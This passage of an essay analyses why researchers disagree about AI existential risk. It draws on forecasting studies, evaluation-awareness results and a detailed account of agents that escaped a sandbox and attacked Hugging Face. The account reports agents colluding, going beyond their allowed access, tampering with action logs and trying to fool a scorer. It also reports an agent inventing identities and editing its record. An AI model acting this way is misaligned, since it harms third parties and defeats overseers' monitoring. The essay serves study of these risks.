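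Summerfield and colleagues want better experiments, but they don't claim that future models are unlikely to scheme. Some newer studies have tried to provide such experiments. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for logical inconsistencies in a model's decisions across different roles. If a model recommended replacing an old system when it had the role of the new system, but not when it had the role of the old one, it would show a bias that conflicting instructions couldn't explain.

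Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, tested whether reinforcement learning makes such behaviour more common. They gave 76 scenarios about evading shutdown, self-copying, deception and the like to 16 versions of Olmo 3, saved at successive stages of training. Another model judged whether each response contained the relevant kind of reasoning. It found such reasoning in 19 of the 76 after the model had learned from example answers, and in 29 after training on people's preferences. The count rose to 35 early in reinforcement learning on automatically graded tasks, then fell to 9 by the end. The rate also fell in a larger version of Olmo, from 36% to 22%, though they compared only the start and the end for that model.

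This counts against the prediction that more reinforcement learning always brings more power-seeking. The early peak is doubtful, because a second judge agreed with the first on only 55% of responses at that stage, barely more than chance. The final fall is better supported, but each response was limited to 1,024 tokens, and a model that had learned to reason at greater length might have run out of space before it reached a plan.

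The scenarios also measure a model's written answers rather than its actions. Olmo's reinforcement learning consisted largely of tasks such as maths problems, which don't reward staying switched on for longer, so even someone who firmly believes in instrumental convergence might not expect it to teach self-preservation. The argument predicts the most resistance to shutdown from agents with long-running projects and real resources to protect, and neither the maths problems nor the written scenarios gave a model either.

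## Whether faults would be noticed and repaired in time

A system with a wrong goal and a reason to resist shutdown does little harm if people catch it early. Some of the researchers Gates interviewed expected testing to catch such systems, and the Facebook debate about the coffee robot ended on much the same question. Engineers have made aircraft and power stations fairly safe without getting either right the first time. The fifth step of the argument is that they may not have the same chance with AI.

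### Safety by default

In 2019 AI Impacts interviewed Paul Christiano, Rohin Shah, Adam Gleave and the economist Robin Hanson, four researchers who thought AI would probably turn out safe "by default", without special effort from people worried about the distant future. According to Shah's newsletter summary of the interviews, they found the traditional arguments for danger unconvincing and a sudden jump in capability unlikely. They also thought the problem would be easier to solve once there were powerful systems to study, and they expected machine learning researchers to work on it as the evidence came in.

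In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, Shah estimated a roughly 90% chance that AI would not cause extinction by working against people, even without extra help from people like him. He reasoned that if capability grows gradually, systems will fail in small ways before they fail in large ones, and he expected researchers to learn from the small failures. He gave the example of fairness, which attracted a great deal of research once somebody noticed that AI systems were not particularly fair. Companies kept using the systems in the meantime, which he thought was the right decision because the benefits outweighed the harm.

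He also expected people to notice deception early. A system could hardly cause extinction without deceiving people, because they would otherwise see what it was doing and switch it off. He would therefore be very surprised if nobody had first caught a system deceiving people in some less serious case.

Nobody wants to build a misaligned system, for both commercial and personal reasons. Shah did not think competition weakened these incentives much. A company that goes a little faster gains a little more influence over the future, but it also makes extinction slightly more likely, and extinction would kill its own staff too. He considered that a bad tradeoff for every competitor.

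Safeguards can catch most faults together even if none is perfect. Suppose a developer has four (training, testing, monitoring and a sealed test environment) and each misses one dangerous fault in ten. If the misses are independent, all four will miss the same fault only once in 10,000 cases. But if 2% of dangerous faults get past all four for the same reason, the developer will miss at least one in 50, however good each safeguard is against the rest.

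The four researchers also said what would change their minds, or gave reasons that events have since tested. Hanson thought powerful AI was probably centuries away and that most early safety work would be wasted, because such work is much more useful once there is a concrete design. Developers now have concrete designs, so his reasoning supports doing the work today. Gleave said he would worry more if he saw an arms race, or evidence that training produces systems with goals of their own, and less if AI researchers took up safety problems unprompted. All three have happened to some extent. Researchers told Huo (2026), in *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried*, that the leading companies are too focused on racing and that safety is falling behind. The experiments on reward-seeking are some evidence of learned goals, and staff at those companies carried out several of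 them.

Christiano had expected that if he changed his mind, it would be because of evidence from more powerful systems, such as one that behaved well only until it could get away with behaving badly. In 2019 he estimated that AI risk reduced the expected value of the future by about 10%. His warnings in 2026 make clear that he no longer expects AI to be safe by default.

### Repairs that only seem to work

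Rohin Shah suspected that the real disagreement was over whether machine learning researchers would repair the cause of a fault or apply a "bandaid fix that doesn't scale". He didn't know why people's intuitions about this differed. In his summary, machine learning researchers expect to try many things until something works, while MIRI expects trial and error to yield only solutions that appear to work. One reader of the newsletter agreed with MIRI on this point, arguing that the field has a strong habit of applying random fixes until the result looks right.

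Developers acting in good faith can mistake a hidden fault for a repair. Suppose a developer finds a model cheating and tries 100 changes to its training. Twenty stop the cheating, 10 teach the model to cheat only when it is unlikely to be caught, and 70 do nothing. The developer keeps the 30 changes that pass a test for cheating, but a third of them have only hidden the fault. A second test, kept out of all decisions about training, would expose a model that had learned only the quirks of the first test, but not one that had learned to recognise tests in general.

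Competition makes the quick repair more tempting, and a company that stops to look for the cause may achieve little. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* estimates that removing any one company from the race would slow progress by less than 10%, since its staff and computing power would go to its rivals. In summer 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to find ways of pacing AI development. They would have had less reason to sign if they thought their own employer could solve the problem by slowing down.

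Shah's argument about racing depends, as he acknowledged, on everyone in the race believing the risk is real. Someone who puts the risk near zero sees only the benefit of going faster, and a competitor who does see the risk may then feel obliged to keep up. LeCun and Christiano currently disagree about the danger, and Shah said he would worry more if it was real and people still disagreed about it when powerful systems arrived.

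A failure might also leave nobody able to try again. Shah's 90% estimate depended heavily on progress being gradual. He gave a 70% chance of doom if there were a sudden jump instead, though he was very unsure of that number. Astral Codex Ten accepts that people start paying attention once a predicted problem begins, and counts this as a cause for optimism. But it expects a real superintelligence to understand this as well as anyone and to avoid giving a useful warning.

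At an event in Seoul on 12 October, LeCun said that AI develops gradually across many fields, so no superpowered system can appear overnight and rule humanity. Park Ji-eun (2026) reports in the South Korean outlet iNews24 that he also said developing AI is safer than building jets, given proper safety standards. Engineers improved jet engines by learning from failures, but they could also rely on an engine to run in much the same way on a wing as on a test stand. It is no longer clear that AI models will behave in much the same way in use as they do in tests.

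### Mythos 5.2 and evaluation awareness

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it may be being tested. A familiar precedent is the software in Volkswagen's diesel cars, which detected the conditions of an emissions test and cut pollution only while the test lasted. Researchers uncovered the trick by measuring the cars' emissions on the road. Engineers had written that behavior into the software, but a language model could learn something similar without anyone intending it, because its training data includes a great deal about AI testing and it is graded during much of its training.

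Anthropic tested whether Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, would use files or credentials from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated computing environment. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that it did so in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. That looks like the kind of repair Shah predicted. But *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

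Let *p* be the share of cases in which a model suspects a test, *a* its rate of misbehaviour when it does, and *b* its rate when it doesn't. The rate that testers observe is

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*.

If suspicion makes no difference, *a* and *b* are both 3.1% and the repair is real. But if the model never misbehaves when it suspects a test, and *p* is 0.96, *b* could be as high as 78% and testers would still observe 3.1%. Testers can therefore learn very little about unsuspecting behaviour from an overall rate when the model is nearly always suspicious.

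This calculation combines two different sets of tests, so it shows only how wide the range could be. A model that considers whether it is being tested may also not believe that it is, and might behave the same way regardless. There is some evidence against the worst case. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 misbehaved in 3.3% of the sandbox scenarios, almost the same rate as Mythos 5.2, although Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion more often than other recent Claude models. If suspicion alone kept misbehaviour low, the two rates would probably differ more. But a model can presumably suspect a test without mentioning it. Anthropic rated the risk of dangerous high-stakes behaviour as low, but accepted that the suspicion makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

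More tests of the same kind wouldn't narrow the range much. Researchers could compare the few cases in which the model shows no suspicion with the rest, or suppress the model's internal representation of being tested, much as Anthropic did with Fable 5's representation of a grader. They could also watch what models do in ordinary work, as the researchers did with the cars, but then the faults would happen in real use and someone would have to notice them.

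### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best evidence about whether anyone would notice is the incident of July 2026. Two detailed accounts of it came out on 26 August. OpenAI published one, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes what two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research found during six days at OpenAI, for which the company did not pay them.

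OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to test how well its models could exploit flaws in software. Most were copies of a research model it never intended to release. Each was supposed to work alone and without internet access. An agent had to use one particular flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of text from a program, but the benchmark's designers estimated that 30% to 40% of the tasks were impossible to complete that way.

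Agents given impossible tasks looked for other ways to pass. Some found they could leave messages for one another on a shared internal system, and about 1,200 eventually joined in, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. They divided up the work, got onto the internet and shared what they found. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, gaining control of parts of its systems and obtaining some private data.

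OpenAI's scorer checked only whether the agents produced the hidden text, which they already had a way to work out. But they had read the benchmark's paper and concluded that the scorer would also check how they got the text. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face were trying to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. Their days of hacking gained them nothing, because the scorer had no such check.

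The order of events matters for the fifth step, because it shows who noticed what, and when.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run leaves the first known message for other agents |
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent using the messages and getting forbidden internet access |
| 4–5 July | Heavy use by agents causes an outage; the security team starts closing the gaps it finds and later rebuilds the system |
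| 7–8 July | Tests resume, and within a day agents are exchanging messages again |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks them out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was responsible |
| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI leads it to the agents' activity |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were behind the attack |

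Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the attack before OpenAI, which was running the agents. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face reported catching and containing an attack by an autonomous AI agent five days before OpenAI came forward. OpenAI discovered that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026).

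An optimist can fairly point out that ordinary security work caught the attack, but it ended partly by luck. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an unrelated process probably killed them. Activity had already fallen sharply when Hugging Face shut out the rest.

OpenAI also had AI monitors that might have caught the problem much sooner. These monitors read the reasoning that its models write down before acting, but OpenAI wasn't running them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The ones it had in July might have done worse, because OpenAI has since improved its monitoring with this incident in mind. Still, the agents' reasoning was legible and mostly candid. The agents went to great lengths to tamper with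 the records of their actions, but the investigators found no sign that they tried to disguise their reasoning. This supports Shah's hope that people would be able to see what a system was up to, as long as someone was monitoring it.

The four safeguards in the earlier example worked well only if they failed independently, but in July they failed together. OpenAI had deliberately run the tests with fewer protections than its products have, to see the models' full abilities. That one decision removed several layers at once, and the agents then found flaws in the sandbox, the main remaining layer.

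### What OpenAI repaired

The incident also bears on whether developers repair causes or symptoms, because OpenAI responded twice. In early July it closed a security hole, removed exposed credentials, rebuilt the system the agents had been using and restarted the tests. Accounts differ on what it was trying to fix. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had found the agents' messages and taken away their ability to post them, which would mean the agents got around a patch within a day of restarting. OpenAI later wrote that the rebuild cleared the messages as a side effect, and that the leaders handling the outage didn't know what the messages meant. In that case, nobody tried to repair the fault, because what one team had seen in May hadn't reached the people in charge.

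The second response was much more extensive. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the models it was preparing for release and kept its largest planned run on hold, at what it describes as significant cost. It now requires monitoring for all such training and testing of its stronger models when they can use tools. If the monitors raise one of the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a similar change at that company, so that a serious alert reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week.

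OpenAI is also changing what it rewards. Its graders will give credit to a model that recognises a broken task and stops or asks for help. Earlier training had given agents little reason to stop, so this change addresses a cause, as Shah predicted researchers would. The new objective may have its own faults. For example, a model might learn to declare a hard task broken, so a grader would need to be able to tell broken tasks from hard ones.

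As the optimists predicted, a small failure came first and the developer took it seriously. But the warning signs were present for seven weeks before OpenAI responded in proportion to them, which is a long time if Christiano is right about how fast AI might soon improve. The seriousness of the response also owed little to OpenAI's own judgement of the early signs. It came after the agents had attacked another company, and a failure confined to OpenAI's own systems might have drawn less attention.

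### What the agents were trying to do

LeCun thinks the incident is weak evidence about AI's goals. He told Forlini that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" in sandboxes that were "leaky and horribly designed", and he called such incidents "totally preventable". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, similarly said the incident was the responsibility of OpenAI's management. Forlini adds that an OpenAI safety researcher had named the labs' weak grasp of cybersecurity as a main reason AI might do great harm.

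In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio describes agents that coordinated towards goals nobody had specified, and he considers this misalignment, not just a cybersecurity problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, who have long predicted that training would produce such goals, also see misaligned goals in the agents' behaviour. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) argues that the word "rogue" unhelpfully makes software sound human.

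Part of the disagreement is that LeCun is explaining how the agents could get out of the sandbox, while Bengio wants to know why they did. A better sandbox would have prevented the attack whatever the agents were pursuing, so the state of the sandbox can't settle what their goals were. Investigators have established some of the other facts that could settle it.

| Fact that would help to decide | What investigators found |
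|---|---|
| Whether the instructions allowed the attack | They didn't; they allowed one method and warned that any other would fail |
| Whether the agents knew it was out of bounds | Many wrote that it was, and none seems to have concluded that it was allowed |
| What the agents wanted from it | Of 100 that joined in the busiest hour, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it; 21 wanted to help other agents |
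| Whether scruples restrained them | Rarely; over 90% of those active at the time joined in, and none alerted a person |
| Whether it happens under the protections OpenAI gives its products | It can be more than 100 times rarer |
| How training produced it | Similar cheating increased during an earlier training run, which reinforced it; outsiders haven't checked this |
| Whether the agents would have done worse | Unknown |

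The first two findings count against LeCun's claim as he worded it. Nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face, and many of them recognised this. One wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope, but that its task was impossible and its peers were doing it, so "We should continue." Lambert's milder version, that the agents were attempting their assigned task, holds only if "the task" means getting a pass by any means.

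The third finding helps distinguish an agent that pursues the task from one that pursues the score. These agents expected the scorer to reject any answer they had obtained improperly, but many looked for ways to deceive it instead of stopping. An agent trying to do the task as the user described it would have had no reason to fake a passing result. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents ran small, successful tests of a way to make the record show an action other than the one they had taken. This is hard to explain unless the verdict they expected from the scorer was guiding their actions.

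Wanting a high score doesn't explain everything the agents did. Some ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chances, because the results might help others. OpenAI describes one agent that had decided it shouldn't do unauthorised harm to real systems, but carried on after another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. Bengio's phrase about goals nobody had specified fits this behaviour well, but the agents' training could also explain it. OpenAI had trained them to work together on some tasks, and it believes the unauthorised messaging grew out of that training. The agents may have been applying a useful habit, helping whoever asks, in a place where it did damage.

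The agents also had limits on what they would do. A few abandoned the attack. When one agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, another vetoed this as manipulation of a real person, and the first complied. The agents also seldom seemed concerned with hiding from people. They aimed their tampering at the automated scorer, although people would read the same records.

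An incident at the UK AI Security Institute is more worrying on this point. Techdirt quotes the institute's account of an agent that invented several identities to persuade a volunteer to accept harmful code into public software. When somebody challenged it in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. OpenAI's sandbox can't be to blame for this incident, though LeCun could answer that the institute's sandbox was leaky too. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more cases, across all the major AI companies, in which agents clearly violated their developers' or users' intentions.

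When OpenAI repeated the hacking tasks with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT, attempts to compromise its infrastructure fell a hundredfold. This is the finding that most favours an engineering solution, because a change of setting shouldn't have made so much difference if the agents had a fixed goal that they pursued everywhere. The usual fear about evaluation awareness is that a model will behave well in tests and badly in use, but this model behaved better when the setting resembled ordinary use. That setting was still a test, though, and OpenAI hasn't shown what the model would do in real work over many days.

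Wijk and colleagues had far too much material for three people to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis behind these findings, even though copies of that model had taken part in the attack. It made errors that they sometimes took a while to catch, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them on purpose. They also didn't have time to carefully check how the 100 agents' motives were classified. The account of the main events doesn't depend on the model's analysis, because OpenAI and Hugging Face both have their own records, but the percentages might.

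The investigators did not establish where the behaviour came from or how far it would have gone. Both questions were outside the scope they had agreed with OpenAI. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and to investigate the motives behind the most serious ones. The most informative experiment for this incident would put the same model in new situations, some with an easy way to stop and some with more to gain from doing harm. OpenAI has quarantined the model, and the investigators had no way to run it.

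## Why the same arguments persuade one group and not the other

LeCun and Bengio know the same facts about the Hugging Face break-in but draw opposite lessons from them. People can honestly disagree about how likely each step is in the argument that advanced AI would pursue the wrong goals. Multiplying those probabilities compounds the differences, which explains part of the disagreement between researchers like LeCun and Bengio.

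### How differences multiply

Carlsmith estimated a roughly 5% chance of a catastrophe by 2070 by multiplying six probabilities, each conditional on the earlier premises being true. The first column below shows his figures. The other two columns are made up, one for a more worried reader and one for a sceptical reader who halves Carlsmith's first five figures.

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Worried reader | Sceptical reader |
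|---|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable agents that understand power | 65% | 90% | 32.5% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | 40% |
| Aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 80% | 20% |
| Some that people deploy seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 90% | 32.5% |
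| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 80% | 20% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| All six | 5.1% | 44.3% | 0.16% |

The two made-up readers' final estimates differ by a factor of 276, though the readers never differ by more than a factor of four on any one premise. Neither has to find the other's view of any premise absurd.

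Carlsmith is uncertain about his own figures. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He says his central estimate moves between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood. In May 2022 he raised that estimate to more than 10%.

Carlsmith also discusses reasons to distrust the method. People may not fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true. By the fifth premise, misaligned systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage despite any earlier warnings, and someone still picturing today's world will probably give too low a number. The result also depends on how many premises the argument is divided into. Someone who is unwilling to give any premise more than 90% can't get above 53% with six premises, or above 28% with twelve. And a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true, for example if somebody built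 such a system out of curiosity. Carlsmith accepts this last objection and would add a percentage point or two for it.

His reply to the rest is that guessing the conclusion's probability directly can hide how many things have to happen. He tried a version with three premises, which he put at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He acknowledges that this is a weak check, because by then he was used to thinking in terms of the original six.

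Sceptics and worried people also break the question down differently. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) quotes a forecaster who noticed that sceptics list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out, while worried people list the things that must go right for it to survive. If each list has three items, each with an independent 50% chance, the sceptics' list gives a 12.5% probability of extinction and the worried people's list gives 87.5%. Both calculations are correct, so the dispute is over whether humanity survives or dies out by default.

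### Eight weeks of argument

The forecaster was one of 22 people the Forecasting Research Institute brought together in April and May 2023 to find out why they disagreed. Eleven were sceptics who had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing extinction by 2100. The other eleven, who were concerned about AI, were safety researchers or generalists who knew the subject well. The sceptics are an imperfect stand-in for mainstream machine learning researchers, because nine were superforecasters and only two were experts in a relevant field.

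The institute made it hard for participants to avoid the other side's arguments. The sceptics read a series of essays arguing for concern and questioned specialists in AI risk. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the opposing group, and both had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

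The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined narrowly as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Persuasion accounted for little of even this small change. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had reacted to GPT-4, which had just come out.

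Adversarial collaborations seldom convert their participants, so persistent disagreement about AI doesn't show that people are unusually stubborn about it. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of the scholars who had taken part in such projects said beliefs had shifted, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% said it was complicated.

The two groups agreed about more than their headline figures suggest. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned an 88% chance, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work. The two groups also gave similar chances that AI would severely harm humanity within a thousand years, but they disagreed about when that harm would happen. Severe harm meant extinction, the loss of half the population, or very low well-being.

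| Severe harm from AI | Concerned (median) | Sceptical (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not within the thousand years | 60% | 70% |

The figures are medians of separate answers, so the columns don't add up to 100%. Both groups estimated when AI would replace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the future. The median answer was 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics. The sceptics expected a long tail of tasks that still needed people, slow progress in robotics, and slow adoption.

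This agreement is only partly about wrong goals, because the list of harms includes misuse by people. When Rosenberg and colleagues separated the causes of extinction by 2100, the concerned group's median for deliberate misuse was about 17 times the sceptics' (0.5% against 0.03%). For an AI that causes extinction intentionally, it was 600 times the sceptics' (12% against 0.02%). The sceptics accepted that an AI could have dangerous goals, but saw no compelling reason to expect those goals over the many others it might have. They also thought killing everyone would be very difficult.

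The participants then looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change people's estimates. They and the organisers came up with about 250 and made forecasts on the best 33. The most useful one was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation outside the laboratory. For a typical pair of opponents, the answer would close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7.

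If METR found these abilities, the typical pair would end up further apart, because the concerned person would go from 23% to about 31% while the sceptic stayed near 0.2%. The gap is still expected to narrow on average, because METR is more likely to find nothing, which would make the concerned person a little less worried.

The conditional forecasts were not very stable either. One question asked participants to suppose that AI had killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events. After ten minutes' thought, the concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe in that case was 37%. When they had about an hour to think about a similar question, it was 17%. Some had presumably begun to wonder whether such disasters would frighten governments into acting.

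### Standards of evidence

The groups differed most clearly in what they would accept as evidence. One crux was whether, by 2030, somebody would have found a theoretical solution to alignment that most people who had studied it carefully thought should work. If so, the concerned group would have cut their estimate from 25% to 2%. The median sceptic would not have changed theirs, because the sceptics had never been relying on the difficulty of the theory. They were more interested in demonstrations, such as an AI interfering in an election or a developer having to disable a system that had tried to gain power.

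Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, described a similar split in 2022. Researchers who take what he called the engineering approach reason from experience with existing systems, while those who take the philosophical approach think about very advanced systems and take thought experiments seriously. Steinhardt was trained in the engineering approach, but he argued that machine learning researchers should value the philosophical one more because larger systems have repeatedly differed in kind from smaller ones.

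Each approach has a good case against the other. Many chains of plausible reasoning about technology have led to failed predictions, and an argument about a machine nobody has built is hard to check. But past experience is a poor guide to a machine that differs from all earlier ones in the ways that matter. Both groups of forecasters agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but one group thought the extraordinary claim was that AI would wipe out humans, who have survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while the other thought it was that humans would continue to live safely alongside something more intelligent than themselves.

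People can also mean different things by caution. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2001 example of a toll bridge, a cautious accountant assumes that half as many cars will cross as expected, while a cautious engineer assumes that ten times as many will. A researcher who declines to predict anything dramatic is being cautious in the accountant's way. That is reasonable in a scientific paper, but it doesn't show that advanced AI will be safe.

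If standards of evidence explain much of the gap, sceptics should change their minds when they see demonstrations. Hinton and Bengio are the most prominent people who did. Hinton said in 2023 that he had expected machines more intelligent than people to be 30 to 50 years away or more, and that he no longer thought so. He was impressed by what language models could do, and by the fact that many copies of a digital system can learn different things and share them almost at once, which brains cannot do. Bengio says he changed his mind in the months after ChatGPT was released, when he concluded that human-level AI might be years away instead of many decades.

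Both men changed their minds because new evidence about the first of the five steps made the other four worth worrying about, not because they heard a new argument about goals. Bengio had debated the coffee robot with Russell in 2019 and come away thinking that people would probably learn to handle such problems. Four years later Russell's reasoning was the same, but the machines it described seemed much closer. This fits the view of the researchers in 2016 who saw no point in worrying about something decades away.

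Progress in AI can't fully explain why Hinton and Bengio were persuaded, because LeCun had a very similar scientific background, watched the same progress, and wasn't persuaded. He thought language models were a dead end, so he took their success as weaker evidence that dangerous machines were near.

The forecasters' project also gives reason to expect only small changes in opinion. The sceptics put a 5% chance on a developer disabling an AI system that cost at least $10 million after it sought power, for example by hacking on its own initiative. OpenAI's quarantine of the model behind the Hugging Face attack looks like such a case, if quarantine counts as disabling and the model cost that much. In 2023 the median sceptic expected such an event to double their estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe to 0.2%, which would still be a hundredth of the other side's estimate.

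### Whether sceptics have heard the argument

Alignment researchers often suspect that their critics have never encountered the full argument. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* offers some support for this. It found that the experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe, and that 51% of those who replied to Gates's follow-up reported a lasting effect on their beliefs.

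Familiarity with the arguments would correlate with concern about AI even if the arguments persuaded nobody, provided that worried researchers were more likely to read them. Imagine 100 researchers, 20 of whom are worried about AI because of their temperament. Half of the worried researchers read about instrumental convergence, compared with a tenth of the rest, and nobody changes their mind. Eighteen people now know the idea, and ten of them (56%) are worried. Of the 82 who don't know it, ten (12%) are worried. Someone who surveyed the group might wrongly conclude that getting more researchers to read about the idea would make them more worried.

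A before-and-after study avoids this problem because it follows the same people. In March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, gave a talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared the answers of 89 people who filled in a survey before and after the event. The survey asked for the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The mean answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

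| How much they had heard of the argument before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

One other person had heard nothing. The people who knew least changed their views the most. This could be because ignorance had been holding them back, or because newcomers are easily swayed by a good speaker and haven't yet heard the counterarguments. The study doesn't show which explanation is right, and nobody checked whether the effect lasted. The fall among experts is based on two people, who rated their own expertise.

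The audience's views before the talk fit less well with the idea that unfamiliarity causes scepticism. People who had heard a great deal about the argument were not noticeably more worried than people who had heard a little. However, everyone there had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title. Newcomers who found the idea silly presumably stayed at home, which would hide any tendency for knowledge and concern to go together in the wider population. The audience was very unusual, since its average before the talk was ten times the 5% median of Grace's machine learning researchers.

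By contrast, a debate with strong speakers on both sides shifted its audience slightly towards the skeptics. At the Munk Debates in Toronto in June 2023, Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that AI research and development poses an existential threat, and LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against them. The share of the audience that agreed with the motion fell from 67% before the debate to 64% afterwards. LeCun and Mitchell won under the event's rules because they had gained ground, though nearly two thirds of the audience still disagreed with them.

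A shift of three points is weak evidence, but it suggests that the newcomers at Harvard might have moved less if someone like LeCun had shared the stage. The motion was also vague. It could mean that a catastrophe is likely, or only that somebody has to work to prevent one. *Munk AI debate*, an analysis of the evening, compares AI to fires that can spread through a city, which are an extremely serious problem for a fire chief. LeCun could agree that AI needs that kind of attention and still vote against the motion. The analysis also found that the speakers drifted into debating whether dangerous AI was near and whether language models would lead to it, though the motion mentioned neither.

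The forecasters' project is the strongest evidence against unfamiliarity as the main cause of the disagreement. Sceptics in the project had studied the case for weeks and could state it much as its supporters would, but they still didn't believe it. Unfamiliarity may still matter for researchers who have spent less than an hour on the subject, who far outnumber the people who join such projects.

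### Who ends up in each group

LeCun has often blamed the alarm about extinction on effective altruism, and the charge has some basis. The movement has paid for much of the research on AI risk and encouraged people to make it their career. Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close ties to the movement, funded the forecasters' project and recommended many of its concerned participants. Carlsmith was working there when he wrote his report. He describes the people he talks to most about AI risk as "*heavily* selected" for being concerned, and expects this to distort his thinking in ways that are hard to correct.

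This can happen without anyone being dishonest. Suppose many people read the argument and judge it independently, some rating it too highly and others not highly enough. Those who find it most convincing change careers to work on the problem, and the rest do not. The new field will consist largely of people who rate the argument more highly than the average reader did, and they will hear few objections at work. If the average reader's judgement was about right, people in the field will, on average, overrate the argument.

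Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who considers work on AI among the best ways to improve the long-term future, thought the classic arguments had received too little scrutiny for the amount of money and effort people were investing because of them, according to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*. Apart from Bostrom's book and Yudkowsky's essays, there was very little writing on existential accidents. There is much more now, and some of the sharpest criticism has come from people inside the field, such as Turner, Belrose and Pope.

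Selection also affects mainstream researchers. Someone who believes that advanced AI will probably kill everyone is less likely to spend a career making it more capable, so those who stay tend not to be worried. Kestin and Soares suggest that this career choice, along with intuitions about how tractable alignment is, could lower researchers' estimates in Grace's survey. So neither field's average opinion reflects the evidence alone.

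People in a group tend to trust its judgement. Of the questions in the forecasters' project that would be answered by 2030, the most informative for each side was whether people like themselves would change their minds. One version asked whether three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates. If they had, the concerned group would have dropped to 6%, but the median sceptic wouldn't have moved. One sceptic explained that since these researchers hadn't convinced him so far, he saw no reason to follow them if they changed their minds. (Two of the five, Christiano and Nanda, were among those who gave warnings in the autumn of 2026.) It may be sensible to trust people whose reasoning has seemed good before, but doing so means that a change of mind in one community has little influence on the other.

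However, community can't explain why Hinton and Bengio became worried. Both had spent decades in mainstream machine learning, among colleagues who mostly thought the danger remote. Their example counts against LeCun's charge as a general explanation of why people worry, though it doesn't show that the worry is correct.

### Careers and money

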